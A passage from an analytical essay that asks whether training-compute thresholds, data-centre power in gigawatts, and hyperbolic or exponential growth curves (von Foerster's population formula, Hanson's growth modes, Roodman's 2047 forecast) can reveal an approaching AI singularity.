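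Developers also can't repeat the saving for long. By one estimate, post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. If it starts at 1% of pre-training compute, it matches pre-training after eight months, and every increase after that is expensive. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

That forecast is hard to check. OpenAI stopped publishing the training compute of its main models with GPT-4, so outsiders have to infer it from spending, hardware and the length of training runs. Closed models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, have no official total to compare with GPT-4.5's. Compute is easier to estimate for models with published weights, because training takes roughly six operations per active parameter (each adjustable number the model uses at a time) for every token, or piece of text. DeepSeek's R1-0528, from 2025, has 37 billion active parameters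 and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training. The same calculation works for an open model of 2026 if its makers state both numbers, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, the part of training compute that has been growing fastest.

### Compute spent on the answer

A model also uses compute whenever it answers, which engineers call inference. It can write out a long chain of reasoning before it replies, or make many attempts and keep the best. Claude's six weeks of work on the Riemann hypothesis used inference compute, which doesn't count towards the compute used to train Claude.

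*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this threatens the whole approach of training thresholds, since extra inference could make a model below the threshold as capable as those above it. But the performance of a model as weak as GPT-4 might stop improving long before it used 100,000 times its ordinary inference compute. A threshold that included inference would depend on how people used a model as well as how they made it, so the same model could fall below it in one use and above it in another.

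*Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The paper also finds that none of the existing rules imposes a duty based on inference. It lists other ways to stay under a threshold, which Pistillo and Villalobos had already identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of earlier models, or expanding a model that is already trained.

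### A filter or a measurement

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the best case for the thresholds, and they concede most of the criticisms. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect, so compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. They defend it as a first filter because a developer can estimate the total before training begins, a cloud company can verify it without seeing how the model works, and it is hard to reduce without making the model worse, at least while the methods stay the same. A compute threshold also spares small developers, since by their estimate the computing for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million, and for 10²⁶ about $70 million. They argue that models above the threshold should then be properly tested, and that their developers' obligations should depend on the results.

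Some of their argument depends on the state of AI in 2024. They advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning typically added about 1% to the total and at most about 14% in any large model they knew of. Reinforcement learning has since made that reason obsolete. The AI Act's approach is better on this point, since Recital 111 includes fine-tuning and even the generation of synthetic training data. It is less clear whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train the larger model that generated its data, a question Epoch AI also raises.

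Hooker disputes the first link in the chain. She notes that Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and that Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. But these examples compare parameter counts, while the scaling laws use the number of training operations. Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on about 3.5 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, Llama took 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon 3.8 × 10²⁴. Llama still used only a fifth of the compute, so Hooker's conclusion holds, though in a weaker form than the 8-to-180 ratio of parameters suggests. Her conclusion is also compatible with the straight lines that Whitfill and colleagues found, because they held the methods fixed, while her examples compare models built with different methods.

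Whether a crude proxy is good enough depends on the consequences of a false alarm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a mistake does little harm when crossing a threshold only obliges a developer to register, and that compute or cost may be the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate models well. A regulator can accept many false alarms in that case, but someone looking for signs of a singularity can't, because false alarms push the likelihood ratio towards 1, making a crossed threshold weaker evidence.

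Models that cross these thresholds are also becoming common. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028, 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Hooker proposes a threshold that moves each year to catch a set percentage of new models, together with an index of several measures of risk. The moving threshold would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but some models would cross it every year even if AI had stopped improving.

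## What does electrical power tell us about machine intelligence?

Developers of closed models no longer publish their training compute, but many announce the power of their data centres in gigawatts, and outsiders can estimate it independently. A site's power limits how many operations it can perform. It is a much poorer guide to what a model can do, because companies can change every step between the power supply and a finished piece of work without changing the number of gigawatts.

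### From a gigawatt to a trained model

A site that can draw one gigawatt uses some of that power for cooling, so its computers get less. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the organisation estimates the size of data centres, assumes that a site needs 1.2 times the power of its computing hardware if a large cloud company such as Google or Amazon runs it, and usually 1.4 times otherwise. The hardware's share, or "IT power", is therefore between 714 and 833 megawatts (MW).

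The AI chips use only part of this power, because ordinary processors, memory and networking need some too. Epoch AI commonly divides IT power by 1.74 to find what the chips alone use, which gives between 410 and 479 MW. This agrees with *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), which puts the chips' share at less than half of a data centre's power.

Chips also differ in how many operations they perform per joule. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) divides the theoretical top speed of leading machines by the power their sites require, and finds that this ratio improved 1.34-fold a year. A machine of a given speed therefore needs about 25% less power each year. At that pace, a gigawatt would power 4.3 times as many operations after five years.

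Few sites run at full power. Epoch AI estimates that idle time and maintenance reduce average consumption to 60–80% of capacity. A chip can also draw power while it waits for data, so the number of useful operations may be much further below its maximum than power consumption is.

The owner then decides how to use the chips. Ostrovsky reports that the final training run accounts for less than a quarter of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Answering users' questions also takes compute. Elon Musk's company xAI trained its Grok 4 model at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, but in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the site's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). The site's power capacity in gigawatts stays the same when the tenant changes.

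The table applies these steps to one gigawatt in two cases. The first case uses the chip efficiency of Colossus 1, and the second uses that of Colossus 2, a newer site in the same city. Both count one Nvidia H100 chip as 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The share of top speed and the share of compute for one model are illustrative values.

| | Older chips, many projects | Newer chips, one main project |
|---|---|---|
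| Power of the whole site | 1 GW | 1 GW |
| IT power | 714 MW | 833 MW |
| Theoretical top speed | 5.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 9.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Average use of capacity | 60% | 80% |
| Share of top speed reached while in use | 33% | 50% |
| Share of compute spent on training one model | 10% | 50% |
| That model's training compute after 100 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The same gigawatt produces seventeen times as much training compute in the second case, although neither case is extreme.

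Algorithms also affect how capable a system is for a given amount of compute. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that software and hardware improvements together have cut the energy used per AI task at least tenfold each year in recent years. Since chips improve far more slowly, most of the saving must come from software, including smaller models that can do the work of older, larger ones. If this pace held for three years, one gigawatt could do as many of today's tasks as one terawatt (a thousand gigawatts) can do now.

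But the tasks people give AI change. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message. The IEA notes that making videos, reasoning at length or working as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as generating simple text. In one hour, a gigawatt could answer about 1.7 billion short messages or, with the same electricity, complete 1.7 million tasks that each take a thousand times the energy.

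### The power in use now

The largest AI data centre in operation is Colossus 2, with 1,246 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Colossus 2 took the lead only recently. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle, an Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses, first on 6 November, with 1,037 MW to Colossus 2's 946 MW. About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the present order of the top two is uncertain.

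The three largest sites appear below with two smaller ones. An "H100 equivalent" is the computing capacity of one H100 chip.

| Site | IT power | H100 equivalents | H100 equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 789 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Colossus 1 | 340 MW | 276,000 | 812 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 |

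Stargate Abilene, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, has a quarter more computing capacity than the New Carlisle site in Indiana and uses a fifth less power. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) estimates that New Carlisle runs on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide less compute per watt than Nvidia's newer chips. The efficiency gap is wider at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Huawei would need about 2.1 GW of this hardware to match what Abilene does with 0.8 GW. Ranking countries or companies by power alone would therefore put some of them in the wrong order.

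World figures cover a much broader range of computing. The IEA estimates that all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 GW over the year's 8,760 hours. *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (Our World in Data, 2026) puts data centres' share of the world's electricity at around 1.5%. Much of the data centres' electricity runs ordinary websites, company records and video streaming, which have no connection with a singularity.

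AI's share is less certain. The IEA says that consumption by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025 and projects that it will triple by 2030. Tech Jack Solutions' *IEA*, a secondhand summary, puts 2030 consumption at about 465 terawatt-hours. The 2025 total would then be about 155 terawatt-hours, an average of 18 GW and roughly a third of all data-centre electricity.

Epoch AI's list of sites provides a rough check on the 18 GW figure. The 99 data centres on the list can draw 20.4 GW in total, including cooling, and Epoch AI estimates that they hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. If the rest is equally efficient, the world's AI computing capacity could draw about 44 GW, and would average 27 to 35 GW at 60–80% use. This is well above 18 GW, but the list describes late 2026 and AI's consumption has been growing fast. The 46% estimate is also very uncertain, ranging from 30% to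 79%.

### The power that companies promise

A gigawatt figure in a company announcement may refer to chips already running, a building that could power them, or a plan. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, has used all three kinds of figure. It reported 1.4 GW of "nameplate compute draw" at the end of June. According to Heffernan's *SpaceX*, the company's quarterly report defines this as the number of installed chips multiplied by the power each one draws. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will increase data center capacity 7x by 2027* treats the same 1.4 GW as the power of the data centres, only part of which reaches the chips. The company's own definition should count for more, but under either definition the figure is a rating, not a measurement of the power used.

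When Musk presented these results in August, he gave separate figures for power and computing capacity at the end of 2027. *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (Sataua, 2026) reports that he had a "tentative target" of 20 GW of power and cooling, and thought SpaceX would probably reach nearly 15 GW even with delays. He also said that computing capacity would be closer to 10 GW than to 5 GW, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. The two statements are compatible because a company can have power and cooling ready before it has the chips.

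By November the estimate for 2027 was about 13 GW, more than ten times the IT power of Colossus 2. РБК-Україна's *SpaceX за 18 місяців побудує стільки ж ШІ-дата-центрів, скільки Google* rightly points out that this figure measures power, not computing performance. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, consider the target possible. They counted 3.6 GW under construction and identified more than 9 GW of capacity altogether, so at least some of the 13 GW was still only planned.

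Other developers have promised comparable amounts. The Decoder lists agreements by OpenAI for 6 GW of chips from AMD, at least 10 GW from Nvidia and about 2 GW from Amazon. Together these nearly equal the full capacity of all 99 sites on Epoch AI's list. It is easy to mistake planned capacity for working capacity. Heffernan describes Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana as having 1,632 MW "live", but in Epoch AI's ranking that is the power the site should have when it is finished in 2028.

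On 11 November Musk wrote on X, in a post quoted by the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, that SpaceX was aiming for one terawatt a year from Earth, and later more than a petawatt (a thousand terawatts) a year from the Moon. He means capacity added each year. If 485 terawatt-hours is 1.5% of the world's electricity, the world uses about 3.7 TW on average, and at the first target SpaceX would add more than that every four years. Musk says the company has ordered machinery to make 100 GW of solar cells a year, a tenth of that target. He also argues that 100 GW of solar power in orbit is worth about 800 GW on the ground, where night, clouds and winter reduce output. The amount of electricity a gigawatt of solar panels produces therefore depends on where they are.

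### All human brains on 164 gigawatts

Musk has also treated power as a measure of intelligence. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Has An Out-Of-The-World Solution For Solving AI Power Crisis* quotes a November 2025 post in which he imagined launching 300 GW of AI satellites each year. Since the United States uses about 500 GW of electricity on average, he concluded that AI in space would exceed the whole American economy "just in intelligence processing" every two years. But most American electricity isn't used for computing. Ostrovsky puts air conditioning at 12% of it, lighting at 8%, and AI at only a few percent.

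Human brains make a fairer comparison, since they use their energy to think. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so the brains of 8.2 billion people draw a total of about 164 GW. We can estimate how much computing the same power would provide from the cluster of 200,000 H100-class chips already compared with the brain, assuming that the cluster draws 300 MW. Colossus 1 has a similar ratio of power to chips.

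1. The cluster performs 2 × 10²⁰ ÷ (3 × 10⁸), or about 6.7 × 10¹¹, operations per joule.
2. At that efficiency, 164 GW gives about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP/s.
3. If one brain is worth 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, this equals about 110 million brains.

So if the chips used as much power as all human brains combined, they would match a little over 1% of those brains. But the result depends on which estimate is used for the brain.

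| Estimate for one brain | Operations per joule in the brain | Cluster power needed to match one brain | Brains matched on 164 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹¹ | 15 watts | 11 billion |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹³ | 1,500 watts | 110 million |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 150,000 watts | 1.1 million |

The common claim that the brain is far more efficient than a computer depends on how much computation the brain is estimated to perform. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain is more efficient by a factor of 75, but at 10¹³ the chips are slightly ahead. Using Colossus 2's chips instead would raise the number of brain equivalents by a factor of about 1.8, which is small compared with the ten-thousandfold range in the table.

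The 20-watt figure also understates the power a brain needs, because it leaves out the rest of the body, just as a figure for chips alone leaves out the systems that support them. A resting adult's whole body uses about 100 watts, which would raise humanity's total from 164 GW to 820 GW.

AI may eventually draw 164 GW, as much power as all human brains. Ostrovsky thinks American AI data centres could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. Someone will probably announce when AI passes the 164 GW mark, but the machines might by then match the intelligence of a million people or exceed that of the whole population. The world's data centres already draw as much power as 2.8 billion brains, but that does not mean they do a third of humanity's thinking.

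### Where a terawatt falls on the Kardashev scale

Musk often presents his power targets as steps up the Kardashev scale. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed the scale in 1964, when he was considering how strong a radio signal another civilisation might send. It sorts civilisations into three types by how much power they use. A type I civilisation uses about as much as humanity did at the time, or 4 × 10¹² watts. A type II civilisation uses the whole output of its star, and a type III civilisation uses that of its galaxy.

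The steps between the types are enormous, so the American astronomer Carl Sagan later turned them into a continuous scale:

*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) / 10

*P* is the civilisation's power in watts. Type I now begins at 10¹⁶ watts, type II at 10²⁶ and type III at 10³⁶. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts across all forms of energy, including fuel for cars and heating. The logarithm of that number is 13.30, so *K* is 0.73.

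Because the scale is logarithmic, using ten times as much power adds 0.1 to *K*. Another terawatt would raise humanity's total from 20 to 21 TW, and *K* from 0.730 to 0.732. SpaceX's 13 GW would change only the fifth decimal place. Humanity would need 500 times its present power to reach type I on Sagan's version of the scale.

The Kardashev scale is a poor way to detect a singularity. AI could transform science while humanity's rating, *K*, stayed at 0.73, since data centres account for only about 0.3% of the power in the formula. Waste also raises a civilisation's rating, for example when badly insulated houses take more fuel to heat. Kardashev had no reason to correct for this, because sending a strong radio signal takes a lot of power regardless of the senders' intelligence.

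### A millionth of the Sun

In a June 2026 interview, Musk said that humanity uses much less than a trillionth of the Sun's power and is "practically nowhere" on the way to type II (Musk, 2026, *Elon Musk explains why Starship is key to harnessing the Sun's power*). He said that humanity would have to increase its consumption by much more than a million times to use a millionth of the Sun's power. Both comparisons are correct. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and humanity uses 2 × 10¹³, about a twentieth of a trillionth of that. A millionth would be 3.8 × 10²⁰ watts, or 19 million times what we use now. It is also about 2,000 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so he is right that the equipment would have to be in space.

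A few days later he wrote on X that using a millionth of the Sun's power for AI would give "much more than a million times the intelligence of all of humanity". Business Today (2026) reproduces the post, in which he doesn't explain how he reached the number.

Musk's claim is plausible as a claim about computing. At the efficiency of the 300 MW cluster, 3.8 × 10²⁰ watts would supply about 2.5 × 10³² FLOP/s. If a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, all human brains together perform 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, and the machines would have about 31 million times as much computing power. The ratio would be 3.1 billion at 10¹³ FLOP/s per brain and 310,000 at 10¹⁷. The last figure is lower than Musk claimed, but chips would need to become only about three times as efficient to make up the difference.

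But Musk wrote "intelligence", and his own rule, that each tenfold increase in compute doubles intelligence, gives a much smaller number. If humanity's total compute is the starting point, an increase of 31 million times is about seven and a half tenfold steps, which multiplies intelligence by about 180. By the same rule, even the Sun's entire output would make the machines only about 11,000 times as intelligent as humanity. Musk could object that his rule was about training a single model, and say that he meant 31 million times as many minds. That would be a huge amount of thinking, but a crowd of ordinary minds is not the same as one mind that surpasses them, as Vinge's example of the very fast dog shows.

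The time scale is also a problem. SpaceX's target for the Moon is to add a petawatt of capacity every year. At that rate, it would take 380,000 years to reach a millionth of the Sun's power. If the yearly addition doubled each time, it could take about nineteen years, but the claim would then depend on the doubling continuing without interruption for that whole period, and it would have to begin in factories on the Moon.

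### Why power is still worth watching

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need substations, backup generators and usually rows of cooling fans, all of which satellites can photograph. In the United States, the generators also normally require a public air-quality permit. Epoch AI uses this evidence to estimate a site's power. At a Google data centre in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit. For Stargate Abilene, six sources gave estimates of between 139 and 190 MW per building.

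Estimates based on cooling equipment can be wrong. Epoch AI at first estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. New Carlisle has no external cooling equipment to count. But misjudging the size of a known building is less serious than failing to notice that it exists. Satellite images don't show what the chips are doing, and contracts between cloud companies and AI developers are often secret.

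Power also limits how much AI can run at once. Suppose a company claimed to be running a billion artificial workers, each using as much compute as a brain, taken as 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. With chips like those at Colossus 2, this would take about 850 GW, or fifteen times what all the world's data centres drew in 2025, so outsiders could reject the claim without inspecting any chips. They could not rule out a billion workers that each needed far less compute than a brain, because power limits the amount of computing directly and the amount of work only indirectly.

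It is less clear whether power is the main limit. *Elon Musk warns the U.S. could soon be producing more chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports Musk's view that a lack of electricity is holding back AI in the United States. The IEA finds shortages of electrical equipment and grid connections, but also of advanced chips and the fast memory they need. It expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. If memory is scarcer than electricity, a new power station will do little for AI. Ostrovsky thinks American power supply will probably keep up, because energy costs little compared with hardware and companies that can afford the chips can usually afford to power them. xAI once built a 140 MW data centre with its own gas turbines in 122 days.

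A full-stack explosion would probably make demand for electricity surge, so a long stall in AI's power use would be evidence against one, unless efficiency had improved sharply in the meantime. A stall would be little evidence against a software explosion, which needs no new chips. Growth in power use is much weaker evidence for an explosion, because serving more users also takes more electricity. ChatGPT went from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to roughly a billion in June 2026.

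## Can the shape of a growth curve reveal a singularity?

A curve that doubles at a steady pace grows at the same percentage rate at every point. Its steepness alone therefore doesn't signal a singularity, though people often treat the fast growth in AI's use of power and chips as a sign of one. If the power of the largest AI site doubles every year, it goes from half a gigawatt to one gigawatt in one year and to two gigawatts in the next, and the growth rate doesn't change when it passes one gigawatt. One gigawatt, or 1.34 million horsepower, is a round number only because engineers measure power in watts.

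The apparent "knee" in an exponential curve, where it turns from flat to steep, depends on where the chart stops. On a chart of ten yearly doublings, the curve appears to take off around year seven, but on a chart of twenty, year seven looks flat and the curve appears to take off around year seventeen. A doubling time that keeps shrinking would be more interesting than any particular level, though that pattern has misled people before.

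### How doubling times behave

In exponential growth, *dx/dt* = *a·x*, so the growth rate *a* never changes. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with the size of the thing that is growing:

*dx/dt* = *a·x*^(1+*ε*)

For any *ε* above 0, a quantity that starts at *x*₀ reaches infinity at a finite time *T* = 1/(*a·ε·x*₀^*ε*). Each doubling takes 2^(−*ε*) times as long as the one before, so the doubling times add up to a finite total. In the table, the first doubling takes a year in every case.

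| Doubling | *ε* = 0 (exponential) | *ε* = 0.1 | *ε* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 12 months | 11.2 months | 6 months |
| Fifth | 12 months | 9.1 months | 23 days |
| Tenth | 12 months | 6.4 months | 17 hours |
| Twentieth | 12 months | 3.2 months | 1 minute |
| Infinity after | never | 14.9 years | 2 years |

A hyperbolic growth curve can be useful even though no physical quantity becomes infinite. Sandberg points out that theories of gravity also contain infinities, which mark where the theory stops applying. If a hyperbola fits well, something about the growth has to change before *T*. We can't tell from the formula whether growth will take a new form or end.

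### Friday the 13th of November

The most famous hyperbola describes people rather than machines. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. They had collected 24 estimates covering about two thousand years. According to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), they assumed that people differ from fruit flies in a jar, which multiply more slowly as the jar fills up. People cooperate, so a larger population gets better at keeping itself alive and grows faster. The formula was

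*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *t* is the year. This is hyperbolic growth with *ε* very close to 1, so the population doubles whenever the time remaining halves. The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, a Friday. It was also von Foerster's 115th birthday, as the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat noted on the day. The fit had a margin of five and a half years either way, so the choice of day was at least partly a joke. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite number of people and was using the equation to get attention.

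The table compares the formula with approximate population figures at the start of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

On 12 November 2026 the formula gave about 60 trillion people, and there were 8.3 billion.

The formula looked rather good for more than thirty years. Umpleby checked it in *Science* in 1987, in "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still ahead of the formula in 1994, about halfway between the formula's publication and its doomsday. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says population fell behind around 1993, and *End of the world in 2026?* puts the break around 2000. These dates hardly conflict,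 because the actual and predicted curves cross at a shallow angle and the population estimates are inexact.

The real growth rate fell below the formula's in the mid-1970s, some twenty years before the population itself fell below the formula's prediction. Under the formula, population grows each year by 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which was 1.5% in 1960, 2% in 1977 and 3% in 1994. The real rate peaked at about 2.1% in the 1960s. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The real rate has fallen by half since that peak.

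The feedback failed because more technology and wealth stopped leading to more children. The global birth rate is now less than half what it was in 1960. Biology would have stopped the curve anyway, because a year before the singularity the formula required humanity to double in six months, which is less time than a pregnancy takes.

Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh, argued that von Foerster had built the equation so that it was bound to produce a doomsday, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. That is largely fair, because although the data determined the date, an equation of this form reaches infinity at some finite time for any positive *ε*. The same is true of a hyperbola fitted to AI data.

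### Kurzweil's exponential of an exponential

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time. In Sandberg's account of the mathematics, the speed of technological advance is proportional to the world's knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to that speed, which gives exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds computing resources that grow exponentially on their own. As a result, knowledge grows as the exponential of an exponential, and its doubling time keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero.

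Sandberg asks why the resources should grow at their own steady pace when more knowledge would presumably help to produce them. If knowledge fed back into resources, the solutions to the equations would reach infinity in a finite time after all. Kurzweil resisted the idea of such faster growth in a discussion with Vinge and Moravec, partly because he found infinite information implausible.

Data could hardly settle such a disagreement in advance, as two equations in Sandberg's review show. Both start from *X* = 1 at *t* = 0. The solution of *X′* = (1 + log *X*)·*X* is exp(*e*^*t* − 1), which never becomes infinite. The solution of *X′* = (1 + (log *X*)²)·*X* is exp(tan *t*), which becomes infinite at about *t* = 1.57. At *t* = 1 the first solution is ahead, at 5.6 compared with 4.7, but by *t* = 1.5 it has reached 33 and the second has reached 1.3 million.

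The price of computing doesn't support Kurzweil's version either, since its doubling time has averaged sixteen months instead of shrinking from one year.

### Hanson's steps

The economist Robin Hanson proposed that growth accelerates in jumps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he estimated world economic output over two million years and fitted it with three exponentials, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, every 909 years in farming and every 6.3 years in industry, so each new mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before.

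In a May 2000 version of his paper, Hanson compared his growth modes with the best hyperbola he could fit to the same data. The modes missed the data by 1.7% on average and the hyperbola by 10%. The hyperbola also reached infinity in 2004. The modes fit better partly because they have more adjustable parameters, which would help them fit any history.

Hanson calculated that if the next jump resembles the earlier ones, the economy will eventually double about every one to two weeks. The pattern is less convincing on timing, because the next growth mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996 if industry lasts for as many doublings as hunting or farming did. Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, and two past jumps are a very small sample.

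His preferred fit also implied faster growth after 2000 than occurred. It treats the industrial transition as slow and still under way in 2000, with the economy doubling about every fifteen years and the doubling time falling towards 6.3 years. After 2000, world output took nineteen years to double.

In Hanson's model, the doubling time is constant within a growth mode, so a steady exponential is no evidence that a jump to a faster mode is far off. He suggests looking for a small part of the economy that already grows at the faster mode's pace, and AI computing is an obvious candidate. But he warns that fast-growing sectors are common, and nearly all slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them. If the power of the largest AI site doubled every year from Colossus 2's 1,246 MW, within twelve years it would need all the electricity the world now uses.

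### Roodman's 2047

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) returns to the hyperbolic growth model and adds random shocks. Roodman worked for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know whether explosive growth was plausible enough to influence its grants. His data run from 10,000 BCE, when he puts world output at $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars, to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. In his model, the growth rate of output depends on its level, and the effects of shocks carry forward, so a plague in one century delays later growth.

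Starting from 2019, half of the model's possible futures reach infinity by 2047, with a 95% range of sixteen years either way. The chance of no explosion is 1 in 10⁶⁹. That figure assumes the equation is right, and a wrong equation is by far the more likely reason for the forecast to fail.

The model comes from fairly ordinary economics. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. It reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The economy can now add four times as much to each stock, raising each from two to six, so output rises to 6 × 6, or 36. Growth speeds up because the economy reinvests some of its output in technology. This doesn't happen in Robert Solow's standard growth model, where technology improves at a fixed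 rate whatever the economy does.

Roodman tested his model by fitting it to the data before a given date and simulating what came next. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though those fits included the earlier surge. All four data points since 1990 were low relative to the simulations. The model therefore underestimated how suddenly growth would rise in the industrial revolution and overestimated recent growth.

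Roodman later put *ε* at about 0.55. A smooth hyperbola with that exponent that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% in 2019, but world output had grown by only about 3.7% a year since 2000. A similar gap appeared in population in the 1980s, when the growth rate had already departed from the hyperbola although the level still seemed to fit.

Even so, Roodman (2026) reports a median of 2047 in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. He contrasts this with a more conventional forecast in which growth settles at 2.5% a year or less. He takes the result as a reason to think the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, though he doesn't expect infinite output. He considers AI the most plausible route to another explosion.

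*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* derives a nearer prediction from the model, a 50% chance that output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043. It also finds that some standard growth models can explain why growth hasn't risen since 1880. In those models, super-exponential growth can come from a feedback loop in which more output leads to more people, and that loop broke in the twentieth century. It might resume if companies could copy artificial workers cheaply, but we can't tell from the past growth curve whether they will.

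### How good are the old numbers?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, objected that nobody knows the distant past well enough to fit any of these curves. In the discussion under his post *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, he says even population estimates for 1500 to 1800 are guesswork for most of the world. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's then-current population could differ by 15%. When he fitted the hyperbolic equation to population up to 1700, his range for the exponent was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for ordinary exponential growth.

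Another commenter's calculation shows that the evidence for accelerating population growth depends heavily on the estimate for the year 0. If population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same rate of growth since 10,000 BCE would have multiplied it by 13,000 before the year 0. That is far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for the year 0 is off by half, and population only doubled by 1500, the same reasoning gives a hundredfold increase, which is much more plausible, and the evidence for a speed-up largely disappears.

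Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population atlas many of these studies use, acknowledged that some of their figures were guesses. Roodman quotes them as writing, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

Output figures don't provide independent evidence for the early period. Roodman's $1.6 billion for 10,000 BCE is four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that output rose roughly with the square of population between the years 1 and 1973. If population follows a hyperbola with *ε* = 1, its square follows one with *ε* = 0.5. Roodman's 0.55 is close to that, so his curve may be largely von Foerster's population curve squared.

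Garfinkel thinks a few changes of regime fit what historians know at least as well as a single equation does. Foragers couldn't accumulate much capital, farmers depended on muscle and wood for energy, and industrial societies have fossil fuels and organised research, so he sees little reason to expect one equation to cover all three kinds of society.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel was mainly attacking the claim that *ε* equals 1, while any value above 0 leads to a singularity. This is correct, but Garfinkel's range also includes 0. Roodman's other reply is stronger. He accepted that growth might come in episodes but pointed out that this offers little reassurance, since Hanson's episodes also end in doubling times of days. The next jump could follow within days and bring doubling times of seconds.

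### Many dates for infinity

Fitted hyperbolas reach infinity at very different dates. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) fits simple hyperbolas to population and output and denies that the industrial revolution altered either curve. Its published parameters imply infinite population in about 2044 and infinite output in 1979. Sandberg also lists a formula by Gerald Hawkins, based on five "mindsteps" in human thought, and one by Laurent Nottale and colleagues, based on economic crises.

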